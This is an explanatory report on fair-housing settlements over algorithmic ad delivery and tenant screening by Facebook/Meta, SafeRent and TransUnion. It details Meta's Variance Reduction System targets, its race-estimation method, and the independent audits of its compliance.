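HUD was considering a similar approach for the whole housing market. In August 2019 it proposed a rule under which a company could defeat a disparate impact claim by showing that its model predicted something legitimate and did not rely on close substitutes for protected characteristics. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that their results showed why this would fail. The proposal was stricter than Facebook's settlement because it covered proxies regardless of what they were called, but a model could still pass if each input on its own was only weakly related to race.

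The housing groups could raise the audit's findings at their meetings with Facebook, but they could not sue over them. In the settlement they had given up any claim over Facebook's audience selection tools, including claims that might arise during the agreement's three-year term. The government had made no such promise, and its 2022 complaint challenged both versions of the tool.

Removing inputs is still a good remedy for deliberate exclusion by advertisers, because an advertiser can't misuse an option that no longer exists, but it fails when the developer's own model produces the skew.

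### Changing who sees the ad

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta kept the earlier limits on targeting and added government supervision. Meta had to give the department 30 days to object to any new targeting option for housing ads, and needed a judge's approval to add one still in dispute. The government had given up on repairing Special Ad Audiences and required Meta to stop using the tool for housing ads by the end of 2022, without going back to Lookalike Audiences.

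The main change concerned delivery, which the 2019 settlement had left to further study. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the audience that saw a housing ad more closely match the audience eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Meta can use whatever inputs it likes to predict clicks, as long as the two audiences are close enough. But it must measure race to know whether they are, whereas Facebook's first remedy tried to keep such information away from the algorithm.

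The parties signed before deciding how close the audiences had to be. They gave themselves until December 16, 2022, to agree on targets. If they failed, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year and the Justice Department would take Meta to court. They did agree, and in January 2023 the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026.

The delay was sensible because nobody knew in June what the new system could achieve. But Meta ran the tests that would inform the targets, so it knew more than the government about how much improvement was feasible. The judge also approved the settlement without knowing how strict the targets would be. The government could protect itself by threatening to sue, but the threat would have been less convincing if Meta had expected to win.

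Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the FHA allowed. Facebook had paid the four housing groups about 17 times as much in 2019. A penalty of that size means little to Meta, so the settlement's force came from the engineering work, the outside review and the prospect of returning to court. Meta also had to pay the independent firm that would verify Meta's reports every four months.

The government alleged discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability, familial status and national origin, but the VRS covers only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. A delivery algorithm could therefore meet every target while steering apartment ads away from parents.

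The VRS also uses the advertiser's eligible audience as its standard. If a landlord draws a circle around a mostly white area, the system's target is a mostly white audience. The system corrects the skew that Meta adds, while the targeting limits are meant to restrain the landlord.

### Withholding a score from landlords

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) bars SafeRent for five years from giving landlords a SafeRent Score for applicants with vouchers. SafeRent also can't recommend accepting or declining these applicants on the basis of any tenant screening score. Landlords receive the underlying records and have to judge the applicants themselves. The settlement did not require SafeRent to change its algorithm.

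The rule depends on the product. Landlords who use the "affordable" version of SafeRent's product get no score for any applicant. Landlords who use the "market" or "no-credit" versions must certify that the applicant has no voucher before they can see a score. SafeRent does not have to investigate whether the certification is true, so a landlord who lies will get the score, and the applicant may never know unless the landlord mentions the score in a rejection letter.

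SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the tenants' lawyers. The other $1.175 million was for rejected applicants, the cost of running the settlement, and awards of up to $10,000 each for Mary Louis and Monica Douglas. Judge Kelley approved the settlement on November 20 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) and awarded the lawyers the full $1.1 million.

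Only Massachusetts applicants could claim money from the SafeRent settlement. They had to have used a voucher and lost housing because of their SafeRent Score since May 2021, or since May 2020 if they were Black or Hispanic. The limits on scoring, however, apply to SafeRent's customers generally, and Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented the tenants, describes them as nationwide. This is a large gain from a case about one state, especially because the tenants relied partly on Massachusetts law, which, unlike the FHA, protects voucher holders directly.

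**Choice of validator.** SafeRent can offer a new score for voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance, which had also sued Facebook, finds it valid for them. SafeRent and the tenants' lawyers can agree to use a similar organization instead. Another company's score can also qualify if an organization acceptable to both sides has validated it. The tenants' lawyers can't unreasonably reject a legitimate and reliable organization.

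Some accounts of the settlement simplify these terms. Fortune (2024) reported that a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score, but did not mention the Alliance's default role. Cohen Milstein's summary described validation as a condition for scores that SafeRent wants to use after the five years, but in the agreement validation is one of the five-year commitments and expires with the others.

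The agreement also doesn't define "valid." A score might predict missed rent accurately among voucher holders and still result in far more rejections for Black applicants than for white ones. The Alliance would presumably check for that disparity, but the agreement sets no numerical standard that a score must meet.

A larger gap is that SafeRent can still send landlords a voucher holder's FICO score or VantageScore, two widely used credit scores that predict whether someone will repay a loan, as long as it identifies the source. The tenants' main complaints about the SafeRent Score apply to these scores too. A landlord could set its own FICO cutoff and reject many of the same people. Because the landlord would have written the rule, SafeRent would be harder to sue under the Second Circuit's reasoning in the CoreLogic case.

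The settlement may still help applicants like Louis, because a manager who sees a debt, a voucher and a good reference can weigh them together. Whether managers do this is unknown.

Evidence of compliance is thin. SafeRent had to make the changes within a year of signing, by March 28, 2025, and certify to the tenants' lawyers that it had done so. The five years run from that certification. Kelley's court can hear disputes during that time, but the agreement does not provide for an outside monitor or regular reports. In May 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* listed no developments since the final approval and described the settlement as "presumably still in force." That lack of developments is weak evidence of compliance, because few people outside SafeRent and its customers would notice a violation.

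### Correcting the records

An applicant can also lose an apartment because the screening company has the facts wrong. In October 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), two agencies that enforce consumer protection law, sued TransUnion and its rental screening subsidiary for allegedly putting inaccurate and incomplete eviction records in tenant screening reports. The agencies sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that Carmen Arroyo used to seek her son's file.

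The agencies also accused TransUnion of failing to tell consumers which outside vendors had supplied their criminal and eviction records. An applicant who doesn't know where an error came from may fix it in one report and find it again in the next. The CFPB's *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC* lists possible harms to renters, including longer searches, extra application fees, higher rent and temporary housing.

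According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2023), TransUnion agreed to pay $11 million to consumers and a $4 million penalty. The court's October 18, 2023 order also requires the rental screening company to take specific steps to make its reports as accurate as possible. The $15 million total is more than six times what SafeRent agreed to pay and about 130 times Meta's penalty.

Accuracy is the easiest of these goals to check. An auditor can take a sample of screening reports, look up each case in the court's files, and count the errors. This doesn't require knowing anyone's race or deciding what a fair score would be. The auditor does need access to the reports, and court files can themselves be wrong or out of date.

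However, accurate records can exclude people unfairly. The shoplifting charge against Mikhail Arroyo was real and still pending when CrimSAFE found it. A complete eviction record would show that a tenant had won in court, but a landlord could still reject everyone who had ever faced an eviction case. If landlords file more cases against Black tenants, even an accurate database will reproduce that disparity.

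### Comparing the four remedies

| Remedy | Money | What an auditor can check | What it leaves untouched | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inputs (Facebook, 2019) | About $5 million across five cases | Menus, by opening an advertiser account; the tool's input list, with Facebook's help | Proxies and ad delivery | Options removed; audiences stayed skewed |
| Change outcomes (Meta, 2022) | $115,054 | Actual audiences against agreed targets, with Meta's data | Other protected groups; skew in the eligible audience | Targets agreed by January 2023; reviewer's reports from June 2023 |
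| Restrict use (SafeRent, 2024) | Up to $2.275 million | Whether reports on voucher holders contain a score | Credit scores; applicants without vouchers | No recorded disputes as of May 2025 |
| Correct data (TransUnion, 2023) | $15 million | Reports against court files | Accurate records that exclude one group more than another | Effect on error rates unclear |

Only the Meta settlement sets a target for the disparity itself. The others set rules about what a company puts into its product or sends to customers, in the hope that disparities will shrink as a result. Such rules are cheaper to follow and often easier to verify, but a company can obey them completely without helping the people who sued, which is roughly what the 2019 audit found.

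A restriction like SafeRent's makes sense when a tool has a specific flaw that affects an identifiable group. The SafeRent Score left out vouchers, so withholding it from landlords considering voucher holders removes that error without anyone designing a better score. Withholding scores would be a poor remedy for racial bias across all applicants, because SafeRent would have to stop selling them altogether.

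### Why none of the companies admitted fault

Facebook, Meta and SafeRent denied wrongdoing in their settlements, and Facebook's 2019 agreement barred the housing groups from publicly describing it as an admission. TransUnion neither admitted nor denied the agencies' claims, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2023).

An admission would have helped the next plaintiff. Facebook settled days before HUD brought its charge. SafeRent signed in March 2024, while still defending its CrimSAFE product in the Connecticut appeal. TransUnion had just settled a private class action that raised many of the same complaints. These companies would have demanded large concessions for an admission, if they had agreed to one at all.

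The plaintiffs had good reasons to settle without an admission or a ruling. An admission doesn't help anyone get an apartment, and going to trial for a ruling is risky. Carmen Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center pursued their case against CoreLogic for almost eight years and won nothing from the company.

Trade secrets and user privacy also gave the companies reasons to keep technical evidence private. In 2019, Facebook and the housing groups could each mark material they exchanged during verification as confidential. Meta could bar the reviewer from showing confidential material to anyone but the government. SafeRent shared some information informally before mediation. The settlement then excused the company from producing more, except for the contact details needed to notify rejected applicants. The plaintiffs had seen enough to negotiate, and nobody in the negotiations represented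 researchers or tenants with future claims.

The parties could have published more without exposing the models. In 2019 Facebook agreed to study how its modified Lookalike tool affected ad delivery by gender and to discuss the study with the Alliance. It could have released the totals without identifying any user or revealing how the algorithm worked. Instead, the public learned about the skew from five researchers who had bought their own ads. A publication requirement would have been even more useful in SafeRent's case, because outsiders can't buy screening reports on strangers to check whether the company is keeping its promise.

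## Writing a numerical target for ad delivery

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination but sets no numerical limit on how much an apartment ad's audience may differ from the people who could have seen it, so Meta and the government had to choose one. While Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) in the second half of 2022, the settlement required them to meet every month to discuss tests of the system. On January 9, 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the judge a letter on behalf of both sides with the figures they had agreed on.

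### Measuring the gap for one ad

Under the Justice Department's settlement, an ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Each person is weighted by the number of ads they saw. A woman who saw 300 ads counts three times as much as a man who saw 100, because Meta had three times as many chances to show her the housing ad.

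A group's share of this weighted audience is its eligible ratio:

Eligible ratio = (impressions of all ads shown to eligible users in the group) / (impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users)

The delivery ratio is the group's share of the housing ad's own impressions:

Delivery ratio = (the ad's impressions shown to the group) / (the ad's total impressions)

The variance combines the gaps between the two ratios:

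Variance = ½ × Σ |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|

The sum covers men and women for sex, and Black, Hispanic and white users and everyone else for race. The formula halves the total because every misplaced impression is counted twice, as a surplus in one group and a shortage in another. The letter calls this measure the Earth Mover's Distance, after the least amount of earth one would have to move to make one pile the same shape as another.

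An invented apartment ad might have these results:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 13% | 2 points |
| White | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The gaps add up to 20 points, and the variance is half that, or 10%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, Meta would have had to take 100 from white users and give 80 to Black users and 20 to Hispanic users to close the gaps. The ad just meets a 10% threshold and fails a 5% one.

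An ad can meet the 10% threshold even when Black users get 40% fewer impressions than their eligible share. The formula measures gaps as a share of the whole audience, so a small group can lose much of its share without raising the variance much. If Black users are 5% of the eligible audience, an ad that reached none of them could still have a variance of only 5%.

Calculating variance separately for sex and race can also hide gaps between combinations of the two. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and Meta shows the ad only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. The variance is zero for both sex and race, but no Black woman has seen the ad. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the nonprofit Upturn, criticizes the VRS for leaving out discrimination against people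 based on such combinations.

### How many ads have to pass

The parties didn't require every ad to meet a threshold. They set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads that do:

Coverage = (housing ads with variance at or below the threshold) / (all housing ads counted)

Meta calculates coverage every four months, and the targets rose in stages during 2023:

| Ads counted | Measure and threshold | By April 30 | By August 31 | By December 31 |
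|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
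| At least 300 impressions | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

The December figures applied for the rest of the settlement's term. They allow 19% of the larger ads to exceed the 10% threshold for race by any amount. Different ads may fail on race and on sex, so the targets guarantee only that 72.7% of the larger ads meet the 10% threshold on both.

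The targets had to allow some variance because chance alone produces it. If Meta chose between men and women by tossing a coin for each of 300 impressions, the variance would exceed 5% about 7% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, it almost never would. Chance helps explain why the targets are lower for small ads, but it doesn't explain why 15.5% of larger ads are allowed to exceed 5% for sex.

Meta's own tests are a better guide to what the company could achieve. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-week trial by Meta's engineers. The better of two versions of the VRS cut the share of ads above the 10% threshold by 76% for sex and 54% for race, compared with 92% and 68% in simulation. The engineers blamed the difference on the demands of running the system live and on a simulator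 that only approximated the real auctions.

These are relative cuts. Neither the engineers' paper nor the letter to the judge gives the coverage before Meta introduced the VRS, so the public can't tell how much improvement the 81.0% target required. The target would have been modest if 75% of ads already met the threshold for race, and demanding if only 40% did.

The parties also had to decide which ads to count. In 2023 they included only ads that began and ended within the same four-month period, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by Guidehouse, the outside firm that reviews Meta's figures. A landlord's ad that ran for six months would not have counted. From 2024, Meta planned to count any ad that ended during the period.

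### Changing the result of an auction

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains how the company ranks the ads competing for a space in a user's feed:

Total value = (advertiser's bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. The VRS multiplies the part in brackets by another number to raise or lower the housing ad's chance of winning.

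For example, suppose the part in brackets is 4 for an apartment ad and its quality score is 1, for a total of 5. A shoe ad with a total of 7 would beat it. The apartment ad needs a multiplier of (7 − 1) / 4, or 1.5, to tie. A multiplier of 1.6 raises its total to 7.4, so it wins. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers its total to 3, so it will probably lose to other ads as well.

Meta uses preset multipliers rather than calculating a new one for each auction. The better version that Timmaraju and colleagues tested had two fixed multipliers, which they chose using past auctions. The upward multiplier was large enough to move a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the downward one moved it to the bottom about 85% of the time.

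The VRS waits until a new ad has received a set number of impressions, then counts who saw it. It adjusts the next batch of auctions based on that count and repeats this until the ad ends. Meta has not published the batch size. It gave 15 impressions as an illustration, which would allow 1,000 rounds of correction for an ad with 15,000 impressions but only 10 for an ad with 150. Meta therefore expected the system to work better on ads with more impressions.

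### Adjusting for race without seeing it

When a user opens Facebook, the VRS must set a multiplier without access to that person's sex or race. Its inputs include a list of numbers summarizing how the user has responded to content and ads in the past. They also show whether each group has so far received more or less than its eligible share of the ad's impressions, but not by how much.

Meta trained the model on a simulation of its auctions that boosted housing ads at random and grouped the resulting impressions into batches. Each impression added a point to its batch's score if it went to a group below its eligible share and subtracted a point if it went to a group above it. A batch with ten impressions to underserved groups and five to overserved ones scored 5. The model received only this total, not which users belonged to which groups. Over many batches, it could still learn which kinds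 of user summary tended to raise the score.

Meta uses one model for sex and another for race. If only one model recommends raising the bid, the system does not raise it.

This design uses the same proxies that made Facebook's 2019 remedy fail, but uses them to reduce the skew. Meta acknowledged that the user summaries probably correlate with sex and race, but stressed that they also reflect many unrelated things. Without that correlation, the model could not predict which users' impressions would reduce the variance.

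To protect users further, Meta adds random noise to the count for each group. This technique, called differential privacy, limits what anyone could infer about one person from a total. Each batch gets its own noise, so the errors accumulate. If the typical error is 3 impressions in a batch of 15, the typical error in the total after 100 batches will be about 30, or 2% of the ad's 1,500 impressions. Adding noise only once, to the final count, would produce a typical error of about 3.

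Guidehouse used simulated users and ads to test the effect of the noise. Without noise, the average variance by race was 5.0%, and 96.0% of the ads met the 10% threshold. With noise, the average variance rose to 6.7%, and only 85.3% of the ads met the threshold. Random errors make two matching audiences look different, so on average the noise makes Meta's target harder to meet. The effect on a single ad can be much larger. One simulated ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs, although the underlying impressions never changed.

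Meta also has not published how much noise it adds. Imana and colleagues questioned why the company needs noise in reports that go only to a reviewer bound by confidentiality, and warned that Meta could say the noise caused any discrepancy an auditor found.

### Estimating race from a surname and a ZIP code

Facebook users report their sex, but not their race. Meta estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the research organization RAND that combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods:

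P(race | surname, ZIP code) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(ZIP code | race)

Suppose that 50% of people with a certain surname are white, 40% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. One of them lives in a ZIP code, and Black people are three times as likely as people of any other race to live there. Multiplying each group's share by its relative likelihood of living there gives weights of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.1, so the chance that this person is Black is 1.2 / 1.8, or 67%. If they moved to a ZIP code where white people were three times as likely to live, the chance that they are white would be estimated at 75%.

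Meta assigns people to a group if the estimate for that group is above 50%. It would therefore count everyone like the person in the first ZIP code as Black, although a third of them are not. If they moved to the second ZIP code, it would count them all as white. The system is meant to enforce fair housing law, but it is especially likely to misclassify a Black family that has moved into a mostly white area.

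These errors tend to hide disparities. In a simplified case with equal numbers of Black and white users, an ad whose audience is 66% white has a true variance of 16%. If BISG misclassifies 20% of each group as the other, the audience appears to be 59.6% white and the measured variance is 9.6%, which meets the 10% threshold.

Meta leaves people out of the race calculation, treating their race as unknown, if it lacks their ZIP code or if too few people live there. It also leaves out an ad's entire audience on any day when that audience has fewer than ten people. Guidehouse judged that these omissions were too few to affect the first report's result.

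The 50% cutoff matters far more. When Guidehouse raised it to 60% on its invented data, without any noise, the share of ads meeting the 10% threshold fell from 96.0% to 59.5%. Real campaigns may respond differently, and 50% is within the range that financial companies commonly use. But that drop of 36.5 points is about four times the rise in the corresponding race target for larger ads during 2023. A coverage target means little unless the parties also agree on a fixed method for estimating race. Meta told Guidehouse it had done this with the Justice Department.

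### The case for the target

Meta argued that the eligible audience was a reasonable standard because housing advertisers already faced strict limits on targeting. Its delivery algorithms also don't affect who is in that audience. Advertisers still choose a region and some interests, so the ads should remain fairly relevant to the people who see them.

The standard depends partly on Meta's past decisions, because each user's weight is based on how many ads Meta recently showed them. Ebadolahi recommends a goal that doesn't depend on earlier delivery. Those decisions probably have only a small effect on the standard, because the count includes ads of every kind and depends heavily on how much time someone spends on the platforms.

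Meta's own reservation was that the standard ignores differences in interest. Employment law considers qualifications and lending law considers people's finances, but the VRS sets the same target balance even if one group is much less interested in an ad. The extra housing ads might then displace ads that those users would have found more useful. This objection is weaker for housing than for specialized jobs, since nearly everyone needs a home. Meta also conceded that people's online behavior may reflect past discrimination, in which case low predicted interest is a poor reason to withhold an apartment ad. One possible solution is to ask users which opportunities they want to see, which Meta raised as an open question and Ebadolahi recommends.

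The government's argument was more practical. Both sides told the judge in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022) that the remedy was "well-targeted" to the allegations and that its key terms were clear. Six months later, the department announced in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that the VRS would "substantially reduce the variances" and operate on every housing ad.

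The target also meant the government didn't have to prove at trial what had caused a disparity, because the VRS responds to a gap whether it comes from the algorithm, rival advertisers' bids, a surge in traffic or chance. Justice Kennedy had expressed doubts about racial targets, but because Meta accepted this one voluntarily, no judge had to decide whether a court could have imposed it.

### Meeting the target without widening access

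Imana and colleagues showed in 2025, by working through the target's terms, that Meta could meet it in ways that help few people. One problem is that the target counts impressions instead of people. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half the impressions would go to each sex. With an evenly split eligible audience, the variance would be zero, even though 100 men and only one woman had learned about the apartment.

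One proposal is to measure reach, the number of different people who see an ad. Meta already reports reach to advertisers, so it has the data. The eligible ratio would also need to change, because it currently gives more weight to people who see more ads. Otherwise, Meta would be comparing a count of people with a count of impressions.

Coverage is also flawed because it counts an ad with 1,001 impressions as much as one with a million. Meta could meet the race target while letting the largest 19% of ads exceed the 10% threshold. To estimate how much this might matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in the United States in 2024 and received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, compared with about 19% for a random 19% of ads. The target allows 39% of ads to exceed the 5% threshold,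 and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3% of the impressions.

These figures assume that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do. They describe what the target permits and aren't evidence that Meta left out large ads. Meta's account of the VRS suggests it did not, since large ads give the system more chances to correct itself. But a company under pressure from its biggest advertisers would have a reason to correct their campaigns less, and no one could tell from the coverage figure alone whether it had done so.

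The researchers propose separate coverage targets for ads of different sizes and budgets. The two existing sets of targets don't separate ads this way, because neither has an upper limit and an ad with a million impressions therefore belongs to both. They also want the reviewer to compare the spending and impressions of ads that pass with those of ads that fail, which would expose selective treatment even if the targets stayed the same.

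Finally, Meta could meet the target by showing an ad to fewer people in every group, which researchers call leveling down. Suppose men and women each make up half of an eligible audience, and an ad gets 600 impressions from men and 400 from women, a variance of 10%. If Meta cut both figures to 350, the variance would be zero, but both groups would be worse off. This could realistically happen when an advertiser has a fixed budget and the VRS steers the ad toward people who cost more to reach. The researchers' ads later showed signs of it.

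Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that an ad get at least as many impressions with the VRS as it would have without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same ad, but Meta could compare large groups of similar ads with and without the VRS, as its engineers did in their two-week trial. Meta would have to keep a small share of housing ads outside the VRS, and the government would have to accept that delivery of those ads might be more skewed.

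## Checking that the target is met

Two groups outside Meta have checked how well the Variance Reduction System (VRS) works. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that acts as third-party reviewer under the 2022 settlement, recalculated Meta's coverage from data that Meta supplied, and found in five published reports that Meta had met every target. Imana and colleagues bought ads and measured who saw them. They found that the VRS greatly reduced racial skew, but that the same budget reached fewer people. Guidehouse did not have the data to detect this drop in reach.

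### Who reviews Meta's figures

Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays for its work, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors in much the same way. The department's power to refuse offers some protection, but a firm that wants to keep its client has little reason to look beyond its instructions. Guidehouse had to review Meta's compliance reports and verify that the company had met the coverage targets, but it was not asked to check whether more people were learning about apartments.

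Every four months, Meta sends the reviewer, Guidehouse, a table with a row for each housing ad that received at least 300 impressions. Each row has a scrambled ID for the ad, its start and end dates, and counts of impressions by sex and estimated race for the ad and for its eligible audience. It also includes the variance Meta calculated. Guidehouse recalculates the variance for each ad and works out what percentage of the ads pass.

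Meta came closest to missing its target on race at the 10% threshold, among ads with at least 300 impressions:

| Report | Ads from | Target | Meta's figure | Recalculated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 29, 2023 | January 10 to April 30, 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| October 30, 2023 | May to August 2023 | 74.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| March 1, 2024 | September to December 2023 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
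| June 28, 2024 | January to April 2024 | 80.1% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 0.0% |
| October 30, 2024 | May to August 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.0% |

Each report covers eight figures, and the reviewer, Guidehouse, got the same answer as Meta in all 40 cases. The match is weak evidence because both did the same calculation with the same numbers. It rules out a mistake in Meta's arithmetic or a total better than Meta's own table supported, but Guidehouse would have reproduced any errors in the table's counts.

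Meta's margins above the eight targets, in percentage points, were:

| Ads counted | Measure and threshold | June 2023 | Oct. 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 | Oct. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 7.0 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 5% | 9.6 | 13.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 10% | 5.9 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
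| At least 300 impressions | Race, 5% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 5% | 8.4 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race, 10% | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race, 5% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

The margins shrank in the March 2024 report because the targets rose faster than Meta's results. For race at the 10% threshold, the target for ads with at least 300 impressions rose by 6.1 points, while Meta's coverage rose by 1.2. A company has little reason to correct its ads more than it has promised, so narrow margins aren't suspicious in themselves. But when a company passes by about one point, small choices in how it samples users or estimates race can determine whether it passes.

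### Testing the calculation on invented users

Guidehouse had only totals for each ad, so it could not check Meta's counts against the records of individual users. Instead, it tested the steps that produce those totals with invented users. For the first report, it paired surnames and ZIP codes from 2010 census data to make about 10,000 people, then gave them a sex and random numbers of ad impressions. By June 2024, it was using 10 million combinations of surname and ZIP code and 10,000 invented ads. Meta ran the invented data through its process 30 times, and Guidehouse compared the results with its own calculations.

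In the March 2024 report, Guidehouse found that the two sides' race estimates agreed closely, with totals for each racial group differing by no more than about 0.02%. This is good evidence that Meta had programmed the method correctly. The comparison could not show how often the method misclassifies real people, because the invented users had no race apart from the estimate.

The tests of sampling were more troubling, because they showed that sampling on its own made Meta's results look better. Meta draws a random sample of a few thousand people from everyone eligible to see an ad and uses their impressions to represent the rest. In October 2023, Guidehouse compared samples with the full invented audience. With the full audience, 74.5% of the ads met the 10% threshold for race. The figure was 76.2% with Guidehouse's samples of 5,000 people and 78.6% with Meta's samples, which were often smaller.

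Guidehouse accepted the method because Meta and the Justice Department had agreed to it in January 2023. That settles whether Meta complied, but the true coverage could still be lower than the reported figure. An error of 4.1 points would be more than three times the margin by which Meta met this target in the next report. But real audiences may behave differently from invented ones, so it would be wrong to simply subtract 4.1 points from Meta's figures.

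Other results varied widely between sets of invented data. In the first report, a 60% cutoff for estimating race caused coverage to collapse, but this did not recur. In the March 2024 report, Guidehouse compared Meta's usual method with a 60% cutoff and no privacy noise, and coverage at the 10% threshold rose from 83.3% to 84.6%. In the next report, coverage hardly changed. The loss from noise alone also shrank, from 10.7 points in the first report to 0.8 in the second.

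The later figures are probably more reliable, because Guidehouse eventually modeled its invented data on a survey of Meta's users and on the variances Meta had reported. Even so, the changes show how much an auditor's conclusions can depend on data it had to make up.

### The faults that came to light

In the third review, the invented data helped uncover a fault in Meta's live system. Guidehouse raised questions about the sampling results, and Meta found the fault when it investigated. The software was supposed to raise an alarm if more than 1% of samples in a day came back with less than 75% of the people requested. Between November 24 and December 31, 2023, about 10% of samples fell short of that level, but the software raised no alarm.

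Guidehouse tested whether the fault could have changed the result by counting every ad with a sample of fewer than 385 people as a failure. It had data for only 38 of the 122 days in the reporting period, so it multiplied the effect by 3.2. Coverage fell by at most 0.13 points, well within Meta's margin of 1.2. Meta replaced the faulty component by January 16, 2024.

The cutoff of 385 was generous to Meta. With a random sample of that size, the estimate of a group's share can be off by five percentage points at the 95% confidence level, which is as large as the stricter variance threshold. But 98.9% of the samples contained at least half of the people requested, so a higher cutoff would probably have affected few ads.

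A larger problem came up in the fourth review, when Meta told the reviewer on May 8, 2024, that it had left some housing ads out of its coverage calculation because advertisers had also given them another label, such as credit or employment. The VRS had run on these 30,063 ads, but nobody had counted the results. When Guidehouse added them, race coverage at the 10% threshold fell from 81.4% to 80.5%, so the missing ads must have passed less often than the others.

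Guidehouse then also counted ads as failures if they had undersized samples or if their impression totals for sex and race differed by more than 20%. Under these deliberately harsh assumptions, coverage dropped to 80.3%. Meta still met the 80.1% target, but its margin on this measure shrank from 1.3 percentage points to 0.2.

Meta deserves credit for disclosing the missing ads. The reviewer could hardly have found them alone, because a table of ads doesn't show which ones are absent. An ad can also be left out earlier, if Meta fails to recognize it as a housing ad. The settlement requires Meta itself to check a sample of ads for such mistakes and report the number to the Justice Department and the reviewer.

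### The fifth report and the missing ones

The fifth report, from October 2024, has Meta's best race results. In it, Guidehouse also acknowledged that privacy noise could raise coverage, though it had previously written that it did not expect this. If an ad has three impressions among Hispanic users and the random noise is minus five, the result would be minus two, so Meta records zero. For ads with low counts, this floor can reduce the measured variance. Guidehouse accepted the practice as standard.

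The U.S. Department of Justice lists an update to this report, dated December 19, 2024, on its case page but gives no reason for the update. The page, last revised on January 21, 2025, lists no sixth report, and no later report appears to be public. Meta had to keep reporting every four months until the settlement ended on June 27, 2026, so the published reviews cover less than half of the period when the targets applied.

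AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, criticized the compliance reports in a 2023 article. According to Imana and colleagues, the article identified important gaps in the information, questioned whether the VRS could be extended to other areas where bias is a risk, and called for "adversarial audits" fully independent of Meta. The first complaint holds for the later reports, because readers can't determine from them how many people saw the ads, what the ads cost, or how they would have performed without the VRS.

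### Running the same ad twice

Imana and colleagues carried out the kind of audit AlgorithmWatch wanted. They adapted the paired ads of earlier studies by making the two ads in each pair identical and varying only whether the VRS was on. They couldn't control the VRS directly, so they used the label that advertisers must apply to housing ads. From statements by Meta and the Justice Department, they inferred that this label turns the system on automatically. They labeled one copy of each ad as housing and left the other unlabeled.

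None of the six ads was really for housing. One was for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. The hair ad was expected to reach more Black women and the golf ad more white men, so the VRS would have a skew to correct.

Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received at least 1,100 impressions. The researchers tested each of the six ads for skew by sex and by race, on three audiences each, which made 36 pairs, or 72 ads. These would have cost $1,440 at full budget.

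To calculate variance, the researchers also needed each group's eligible ratio, which only Meta knows. They estimated it by averaging the results of all the ads with the VRS on, which gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women.

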